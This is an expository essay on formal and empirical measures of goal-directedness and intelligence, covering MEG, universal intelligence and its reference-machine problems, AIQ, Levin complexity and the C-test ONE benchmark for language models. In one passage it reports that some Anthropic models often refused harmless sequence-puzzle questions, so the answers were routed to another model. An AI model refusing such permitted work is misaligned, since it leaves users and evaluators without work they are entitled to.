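*π* is the system's policy, *U* is a possible goal and *ζ* is a possible set of beliefs about the environment. The minimum covers every policy *π′* that does at least as well as *π*, judged by *U* and *ζ*. *C* is a penalty that rises with a program's length and the time and memory it needs. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises beliefs that differ from a standard starting point *ζ*₀ that favours simple environments. A system has high goal-directed intelligence if its behaviour serves some simple goal that no program with a low *C* could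 serve as well.

Suppose a delivery program's goal takes 50 bits to describe, its beliefs about the city take 200, and the shortest program that delivers as well takes 1,000. Subtracting the first two from the third gives a goal-directed intelligence of at least 750 bits. The trivial goal of doing exactly what this program does would give a score of about zero, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the program. A coin that always lands heads also scores about zero, because a very short program can reproduce its behaviour.

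A measure based only on program length would usually give perfect chess play a score close to zero, because a program that finds the best move by exhaustive search is hardly longer than a description of the goal and the environment. Counting running time as well gives a system credit for finding good moves in limited time.

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies in place of outcomes and a baseline that makes policies less likely if they need longer or slower programs. This change handles Ord's string of ten million zeros, which scores very low because a short, fast program can print it. However, someone must decide how many bits to count for each doubling of the running time, which is the exchange-rate problem again. Evaluating the formula also requires ruling out every policy that is more likely under the baseline, and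 Kosoy lists how hard this is to compute as an open problem.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The procedure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, is more practical. It scores a goal by how much it improves predictions of the system's choices. For a single decision among *n* options, the measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\log m_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right],\qquad m_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}$$

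where *s* is the situation, *d* is the decision and *m* is the model's prediction. The name stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success at the goal, the model predicts the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how well the system pursues it. The number *β* sets that level. At zero, the model predicts random choices, and as *β* grows it predicts the best option more and more confidently.

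In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes the right way 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting *β* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, at which the model predicts the right direction with probability 0.8. The model's predictions are then 0.28 bits per decision better than random guessing. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 instead of 0.28 and 0.69 instead of 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because *β* can be negative and the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

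Doubling the utilities halves the best *β*, so the arbitrary unit that caused trouble for measures based on utility has no effect here. If the goal is unknown, one takes the highest score over a set of possible goals. Every system that never acts at random is perfectly directed at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues leave those actions out and define the goals over chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, measuring how directed a language model is at the text it writes would reveal little. The choice of features is therefore crucial, and if they omit the system's real goal, its score may be misleadingly low.

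The measure was tested on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal grew from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of intent. When the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared strongly directed at those squares in particular. The score for a known goal therefore depends on both how directed a system is and how easy its goal is.

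*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It reports similar problems with attempts to find goals inside a model, and proposes instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The sensitivity to chosen features is a good argument against any absolute score, but a weaker one against comparing two systems in the same environment with the same features.

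The bigger limitation for measuring power is that the score doesn't separate ability from motivation. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that badly wants the cheese and a mouse with an excellent sense of smell that doesn't much care may both go the right way 80% of the time, in which case both score 0.28 bits.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by measuring ability independently. They define goal-directedness as

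$$\text{GD}=\frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where *R* is the result on the task. *R*<sub>random</sub> comes from random choices, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is the best result possible with the model's own abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. A model able to reach 17 cm that builds towers of 16.5 scores 0.75. A clumsier model that could reach only 16, and does, scores 1 with shorter towers.

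To estimate *R*<sub>full</sub>, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of a task separately. For the tower task, they recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the real heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the resulting tower's real height.

The model also had three other tasks besides this information-gathering one. In one, it had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build those towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it chose and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all the others, so the model had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and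 Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Most models scored below 1, mainly on the two tasks that required measuring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Three of its five readings were over 10 cm, although no block was that tall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities, and their remaining shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

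Goal-directedness scores didn't simply reflect performance. No model built the equal towers perfectly under disruption, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they scored lower because they were no better than the others at the larger task. Longer conversations didn't explain why models measured less carefully within larger tasks.

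The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, this order also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks involving blocks. On the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities would have allowed.

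The weakest assumption is that a model shows its full ability on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the test underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A low score can also reflect a competing aim instead of a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, though the method could still apply to them.

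*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) continues this work by adding evidence from inside the model to tests of behaviour, since a model that consistently fails may lack ability rather than a goal. It trains probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover what the agent believes about its surroundings and which moves it plans. It then checks whether the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs. If an agent walks away from an exit that it believes is behind it, it may have another aim. If it believes the exit is ahead, it is pursuing the right goal but is wrong about where the exit is. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use, so this method only works if the beliefs they recover are the ones that guide the agent's moves.

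## Does averaging over all computable environments give a general measure?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids the problem of inferring a system's goal, because the goal is to collect as much reward as possible from the environment, which sends the agent a reward after each action. Nobody has to choose a set of tasks by hand either, because the measure includes every environment that a computer could simulate. It gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

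### How the measure works

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. In each round the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent eventually learns this from the results and changes its guess. Chess, a maze or a job can also be described as a series of actions, observations and rewards.

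An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

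The limit on total reward determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent receives 0.9 in every round, while another receives 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while exploring and 1 per round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure with an adjustable setting for patience. If an environment can give only 1 in total, its own schedule of rewards determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

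The weights have two justifications. First, infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total, so some environments must count for more than others. Second, intelligent agents are supposed to prefer simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well gives 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents, on average, for this preference.

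A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with intricate behaviour that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It raises every agent's score equally, including that of an agent that does nothing. A high score can therefore partly reflect easy environments, although those that give every agent the same reward don't affect the ranking.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one scores higher than an agent that acts at random, and higher than Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Remembering more of the past, or planning two steps ahead, generally raises the score further. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and chooses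 the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate *K* for every environment, so the formula is a definition that can't be used directly as a test.

### Changing the reference machine

Suppose the only environments are a guessing game, a maze and a card game, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 in the guessing game and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.5 in all three scores 0.5 × 7/8, or about 0.44, so the specialist ranks higher.

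On a second reference machine, the card game takes 1 bit and the guessing game takes 3. The generalist still scores 0.44, but the specialist falls to 0.125, even though the agents and environments are the same.

A standard theorem limits how far complexities can shift in this way. Each machine can simulate the other with a translation program of some fixed length *c*, so changing machines adds at most *c* bits to any complexity. If an object's shortest program is a million bits long, a hundred extra bits hardly matter. But universal intelligence puts much of its weight on environments with short programs, and *c* extra bits divide a weight by 2<sup>*c*</sup>, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can depend on the machine but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

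Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. For example, suppose AIXI, built for one reference machine, starts by going left. An environment can be constructed that gives no reward forever to any agent that starts by going left, and the maximum reward forever to any other agent. Another reference machine can give this environment 99% of the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

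Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine assigns great weight to an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy. If agents have a finite lifetime, some reference machine gives them all the same score. It combines each action with a hidden random bit, so the agent's choices make no difference to what happens.

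*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) gives an earlier construction that can make any single environment dominate. If that environment is chess against a fixed opponent, the machine runs it when given the one-bit program "1", and runs any other environment only if ten zeros come before its program. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/1,024. Deep Blue would score close to the maximum if it almost always beat that opponent, although Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low.

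Even without such tricks, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) puts the cut-off at a complexity of about 100 bits, though almost all environments are more complex than that. Hibbard suspects that the weighting is backwards. Shorter programs are better when an agent is looking for explanations, but a test uses programs as problems, and longer ones tend to be harder. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) similarly objects that the weights favour the simplest problems and don't measure difficulty. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually shrink if there are infinitely many environments, but a test could still leave out the shortest programs.

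### Why equal weights don't work

The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that every search method performs the same when averaged equally over all possible problems of a given kind. Limiting the set of environments and weighting them equally is therefore not a workable way to avoid the reference machine.

Hibbard proves a version for agents. Suppose an agent chooses once between two doors, and each door gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so there are four possible environments. Each door gives 1 in two of them, so every policy averages 0.5. If the agent then chooses between two new doors, learning from the first result doesn't help, because for every environment that rewards its second choice, there is another that is identical up to that point and doesn't reward it.

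The general proof pairs environments in the same way. It covers finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state, with equal weight on all environments that have the same number of states. Every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard argues that the physical universe is such an environment, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly.

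Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because it doesn't weight environments equally. This is correct, and Hibbard agrees that a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past. But the measure then distinguishes a good learner from an agent that acts at random only because of the weights it gives to environments, which depend on the reference machine.

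We also can't avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two policies first choose differently, there is a computable environment that gives the maximum reward forever after one choice and no reward after the other. AIXI and a policy that does nothing are therefore both unbeaten by this standard.

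### Is there a natural machine?

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so the obvious reply is to allow only natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols a machine may have. Markus Müller tried to find the simplest machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another. He imagined moving at random between machines, with a move more likely when the translation program is shorter, and looked for stable long-run probabilities that would single out some machines as natural. Leike and Hutter report that none exist.

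Another proposal is to allow only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard machine. This excludes some tricks, but someone still has to choose the standard machine, and a harmful machine may also have short translators. Leike and Hutter consider a machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a small share of the maximum reward. If the share is 1%, a seven-bit program is enough to run the standard machine on the harmful one. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but that description is very short for a policy such as doing nothing.

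Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, offer a different defence. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they can first train on sample environments. Training would help an agent that makes one disastrous opening move, but it might not help one that expects disaster whenever it departs from its usual policy, since that agent may never try anything better while the policy still earns some reward. Leike and Hutter consider this lack of exploration the underlying problem.

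Hibbard proposes making the measure less abstract by writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. Short numerical programs often respond smoothly to small changes in an agent's actions, as physical objects do, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical. Legg and Veness likewise say that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

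This reply seems the most promising, but it changes what the measure is meant to be. The weights now depend on a judgement about which environments matter to people, and a different judgement would give different weights. There is a good reason to accept this dependence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because systems that start with knowledge of Earth do better here, even though they would do worse in most other environments.

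### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It avoids calculating *K* by generating environment programs at random. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments appear more often without explicit weights. An agent's AIQ is its average reward across the sampled environments.

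The reference machine runs a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test discards programs that run for too long, since no method can identify every program that will never stop. It also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an environment that gives high rewards whatever the agent does contributes nothing on average, and an agent that acts at random scores zero. Under the original definition, such easy environments raise every agent's score.

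Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the scores rose in this order:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
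| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |

This is the order they expected. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model takes longer to learn, but the others stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score, as one would hope if the test measures something like optimisation power.

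The evidence is still limited. Several of these agents are refinements of one another, so many different tests would probably rank them similarly. Legg and Veness also chose each agent's settings by its results on the test itself. They got much the same results after changing the number of symbols and the layout of the machine's output, but these were small changes to one machine. They describe dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying problem, but take some hope from having got these results with BF, the first and only machine they tried.

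*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments. The results for the four simpler learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of possible actions also seemed to affect the results, contrary to the original report. Vadinský found the test reliable but sensitive to its settings, and suggested that the small differences between agents might mean the environments weren't complex enough. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), he nevertheless judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of its kind. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) later applied it to a learning method based on neural networks.

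### People against a simple learning algorithm

AIQ compares artificial agents with one another, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that people, animals and machines could all take. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the examinee's results, raising it when the examinee does well. They also wanted environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average and the agent's actions can always affect its later rewards. The second condition would exclude the environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs where an agent can earn no further reward after one wrong move.

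Researchers on the Spanish project ANYNT built a simplified prototype of the test and gave it to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. They wanted to see whether the gap between the scores matched the real difference in intelligence, as it should if the test worked (Insa Cabrera, 2011, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*).

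Legg and Veness write that each environment in the prototype had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and that reward and punishment moved through them along a fixed random path. People did no better than Q-learning.

Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure suited the algorithm. People can recognise objects, places and other people's intentions, but these abilities don't help in an environment of nine arbitrary states, where the task is mostly to keep accurate records. A program that knows only one small table cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a test that rates it as highly as a person is a poor predictor of performance on such tasks, even if it does measure learning in tiny random worlds.

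The result counts more directly against the prototype than against universal intelligence. The prototype's environments were far more restricted than all computable ones, and it estimated their complexity from the compressed size of their descriptions. But Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't guarantee a different result. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Someone who accepts the definition could therefore accept a tie between a person and a small table, but would need another measure to predict how well each could do a practical task such as running a business.

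### Is every set of tasks really one task?

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make the more basic objection that a weighted set of tasks, even an infinite one, defines one particular task, which is to do well on that evaluation. They conclude from this that neither Legg and Hutter's measure nor an ordinary collection of benchmarks measures general intelligence.

Leike and Hutter's mathematics supports the first step. An agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in a single environment that starts by picking one of the others at random, with probabilities given by the weights. The agent isn't told which one was picked and has to work it out from what happens. In the example with three environments, the agent would face the guessing game half the time on one machine and an eighth of the time on the other.

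However, the conclusion is too strong. A decathlon is a single competition, but winning it is better evidence of all-round athletic ability than winning the 100 metres. Similarly, a lottery over thousands of varied environments requires an agent to learn and adapt in a way that Hibbard's chess machine doesn't. Calling both of them one task ignores this difference.

Barack and Jaegle go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, so different agents' intelligence can't be compared in general. They imagine a master toolmaker from the Stone Age and a worker in the year 3000 who pushes buttons in an automated factory. The worker produces far better tools and would do better on a modern aptitude test, but would be helpless in the toolmaker's world. Like the wealth and password cases, this shows that scores depend on circumstances. An examiner can still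 give two agents the same tools and surroundings and compare the results, which Barack and Jaegle accept as a measure of performance on that task.

They also accept that results on one set of tasks can predict results on others, but say that experiments need to establish this. They recommend that anyone forecasting how a system will perform in human surroundings make the test as similar to those surroundings as possible. François Chollet's definition, discussed in a later section, also limits its scope to tasks that matter to people.

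To make a broader claim, an examiner could score the agents on several very different reference machines and report a ranking only where they all give the same order. The specialist and the generalist would be unranked relative to each other, because the two machines in the example put them in opposite orders. A second generalist that earned 0.6 in all three environments would rank above the first on both machines.

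## Can complexity supply a scale of difficulty or ability?

Universal intelligence weights each environment by its complexity, but complexity is a poor guide to difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives every agent the maximum reward. Chess is hard enough that nobody has found perfect play, even though its rules fit on a few pages.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, bases difficulty on the solution instead. He defines it as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps spent on failed candidates and on checking the one that works. This differs from the usual meaning of a problem's complexity in computer science. For sorting, computer scientists study how a method's running time grows with the length of the list, while Hernández-Orallo's definition concerns how much searching it would take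 to find a sorting method.

The definition needs a threshold for what counts as acceptable. It also needs enough instances of the task to rule out memorised answers, because a program that always prints 30 gets 30 + 0 right without being able to add.

### Difficulty as the length of a search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general way to solve problems whose solutions are easy to check. The method tries all programs, giving shorter ones more time. In round *k* it runs every program of length *ℓ* for 2<sup>*k*−*ℓ*</sup> steps and checks the output.

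For example, a 20-bit program that solves the problem in 1,024 steps gets only 512 steps in round 29, but gets all 1,024 in round 30 and succeeds. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, round *k* takes at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps in total, so the first 30 rounds together take at most about two billion steps.

In general the search takes about 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> × *τ* steps, where *τ* is the program's running time. The logarithm of that number is the difficulty in bits, 30 in this example. Levin complexity, written Kt, is the lowest such total over all the programs that produce the solution:

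$$Kt(x)=\min_p\big\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\big\}$$

Adding one bit to a program's length doubles the search, and so does doubling its running time, so each adds one bit to Kt. This gives a natural way to weigh program length against time, a choice that Kosoy's measure left open. Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Once the search has found a program with a total of 30 bits, no program that runs for more than 2<sup>30</sup> steps can have a lower total, so the search can cut programs off at that point instead of waiting for ones that may never stop.

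Kt gives Ord's string of ten million identical bits a low score, although its improbability is 9,999,999 bits. If a program that prints ten million zeros is 50 bits long and takes ten million steps, Kt is at most 50 + 23, or 73 bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores barely higher, but a song scores much higher unless some short, fast program produces a pleasant one.

Kt also distinguishes between the two 300-bit tasks, which improbability could not do. Given the two numbers, a subtraction program of perhaps 40 bits finds the missing one in about 300 steps, for a total of about 48 bits. For a satisfiability formula with one solution and no structure that helps to find it, the total is at least about 300 bits, whether a short program tries up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations or a fast program contains the 300-bit answer.

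Even 73 bits corresponds to about 10<sup>22</sup> steps of blind search, but a programmer needs only a few seconds to write the loop that prints the zeros, because they already know a language in which counting and printing take a word each. Like Kolmogorov complexity, Kt depends on the reference machine. If no knowledge is built into that machine, Kt will exaggerate the difficulty of many tasks for a solver who has some.

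### Patterns without rivals

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado built on these ideas in 1998. The examinee has to continue letter series like those in IQ tests. Each series is generated by a program for a very simple computer. The test-makers try programs in order, and the length of the shortest one they can find that generates the series sets its difficulty.

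Any finite series fits many patterns, so the C-test admits a series only if no pattern about as short as the shortest one continues it differently. The series *a, b, b, c, c* fails. The next letter is *c* if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, but *d* if *a* appears once and each later letter appears twice. The series *a, b, c, a* passes because every short program that fits it continues with *b*.

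A rival to the rule can always list the letters shown and then print something else. Lengthening the series excludes this rival because the list's complexity grows with every letter, while the rule's does not.

The simple computer has no general knowledge. The sequence *Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday* is easy for anyone who knows the days of the week, but a program for that computer would have to spell out every name.

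### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE, the successor that Hernández-Orallo presents in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the simple computer with a language model. Programs are instructions in English, and the model runs them by writing out its reasoning and then an answer. The running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it writes.

C-test ONE measures a program's length by adding −log₂ *P* bits for each token, where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the token given the text before it. Common phrases therefore add fewer bits than strange ones. Counting tokens would be a bad measure because, with a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token would count for about 17 bits, however predictable it was.

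The complexity also depends on the part of the sequence the examinee can see. If the model can continue *1, 3, 5, 7, 9* without instructions, the program is empty and only the running time counts.

The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the questions.

The composer generates each question from a theme and a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform. For the theme of Michelin stars, it wrote a rule that takes one item in turn from the star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The sequence begins *1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday*.

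Gemini then validates the rule by following it again without access to the original sequence. It makes two sets of three runs, and this rule met the requirement that at least two runs in each set reproduce the whole sequence.

The composer next writes other versions of the rule, along with rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. Qwen3-14B assigns each one a length in bits. The shortest version of the true rule took 131.5 bits, and every rival had to be at least 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest way to add an exception to a rule. After five terms, the rival that repeats them took only 138.9 bits, so five terms weren't enough. After thirteen terms, every rival took at least 165 bits, and the question passed.

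In the last stage, certification, Qwen3-14B sees the thirteen terms and has to produce the next twenty with the smallest hint that works, measured in bits. With the hint "basic tastes", it failed because it went back to sweet after salty and bitter. With "5 basic tastes", a hint of 31.6 bits, it succeeded after 1,184 tokens. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, gives the question a Kt of 41.8 bits.

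Examinees get no hint and must give the next five terms exactly. Twelve models each tried this question three times, and 14 of the 36 answers were correct. The most common mistake was to put "sweet" where "umami" belonged, as Qwen3-14B had done.

The procedure lets a weak model set questions for much stronger ones, because the weak model starts with the rule and only has to follow it, while the stronger models have to find it. One question that Qwen3-14B certified at 303 bits pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. To get each number, one multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. No model answered correctly in 36 attempts, though nearly all got the colours right.

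### How well the bits predict success

The composer produced 151 questions, of which 107 were valid. Checks with Qwen3-14B found no close rival for 71 of the valid questions and certified 51. The twelve models tended to solve questions with higher Kt less often (rank correlation −0.79).

| Kt in bits | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
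| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This result is impressive because the difficulties come from the questions rather than the examinees' answers. Item response theory can't estimate a question's difficulty until some systems have attempted it, and there are no human completion times for tasks that no human can do. Kt could in principle link two tests even if no system has taken both.

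Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the Kt at which the curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scores 143 bits. He compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Only ten of the twelve models have an ECI score. For those ten, the rank correlation was 0.76 and the ordinary correlation was 0.87. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.97, so the agreement could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

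The results support description length more than Kt as a measure of difficulty. Leaving out running time changed the correlation with success only from −0.79 to −0.78. Descriptions were up to 367 bits long, while the longest run allowed, 12,000 tokens, added only 13.6 bits. Even the simpler count of characters in the rule as the composer first wrote it correlated with success at −0.68. Running time may matter more in tasks that need far longer computations, but this test provides almost no evidence about that.

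The test has the fewest questions in the range where it is meant to be most useful. Hernández-Orallo estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest examinee, should solve less than a third of questions between 190 and 380 bits, but there are only ten questions in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between 3% and 56%.

Some of the results also mix different models. Three Anthropic models often refused the questions, so Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model. He estimates that this other model gave about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Treating the remaining refusals as missing instead of wrong left the main correlation unchanged.

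In three of the 51 questions, the search for rival patterns missed one that was simpler than the intended pattern and also fit the terms shown. One of these questions began like the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the rhyme. Removing the three questions strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

### Where Kt and difficulty come apart

The true Kt is a minimum over all possible programs, but the procedure can try only a few, so its estimates are upper limits. They can be much too high when the reference machine lacks relevant knowledge. Two of the ten hardest questions needed hints that spelled out whole lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models, which presumably knew the lists, answered one of these questions correctly in 61% of attempts and the other in 78%.

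Kt can also make a nearly impossible question look easy. Suppose the rule is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a standard cipher, using a common word as the key. The rule is short and quick to run, so its Kt is low, but the output looks random. A solver looking for clues would find none and would have to test one key after another. A question about months would be much easier at the same Kt, because every term contains clues to the rule.

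C-test ONE excludes such rules only because its reference machine, a language model, can't work through a cipher by hand and so never certifies them. Hernández-Orallo accepts the problem as a traditional objection to using complexity as a measure of difficulty. Kt reflects how much computation a search needs if it ignores clues, and real solvers can differ greatly in how well they use clues.

### Do the bits have a true zero?

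Hernández-Orallo presents ability in bits as a ratio scale, on which one model could have twice the ability of another. If he is right, changing the reference machine should change only the unit, as with the Kelvin and Rankine temperature scales, which both start at absolute zero. He repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, which is a smaller model from the same family, and with Phi-4-reasoning, which is from a different family.

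The twelve models' abilities under any two of these machines correlated at 0.985 or more. Straight lines fitted to the pairs passed within 7 bits of the origin, and the gaps could be due to chance. Compared with abilities under Qwen3-14B, those under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large and those under Phi-4-reasoning were about the same.

Theory doesn't guarantee this pattern. The theorem on translation programs limits how far complexities can shift between machines, but a change of machine could still add the same number of bits to every complexity, which would move the zero, as a change from Kelvin to Celsius does. The case for a ratio scale therefore rests on the data, and much of the lines' precision comes from two very weak models with abilities near zero under every machine. Without them, the lines still pass near the origin, but with wide margins of error.

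The common unit also holds only on average. One question begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*, which are the names of the months reversed, cut to three letters and numbered. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence with the hint "Month names reversed", so its Kt was 50 bits. The other two machines needed the whole rule, which brought Kt to 114 bits for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning. If the machines had differed only in their unit, Kt would have been about 73 bits for Qwen3-8B and 50 for Phi-4-reasoning.

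The scale's zero depends on what information the reference machine already contains. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 questions without a hint, and all 15 measured 8 to 13 bits with that model as the reference machine. One of them lists the Roman numerals in order, and it would measure much higher on a machine that contained no information about them.

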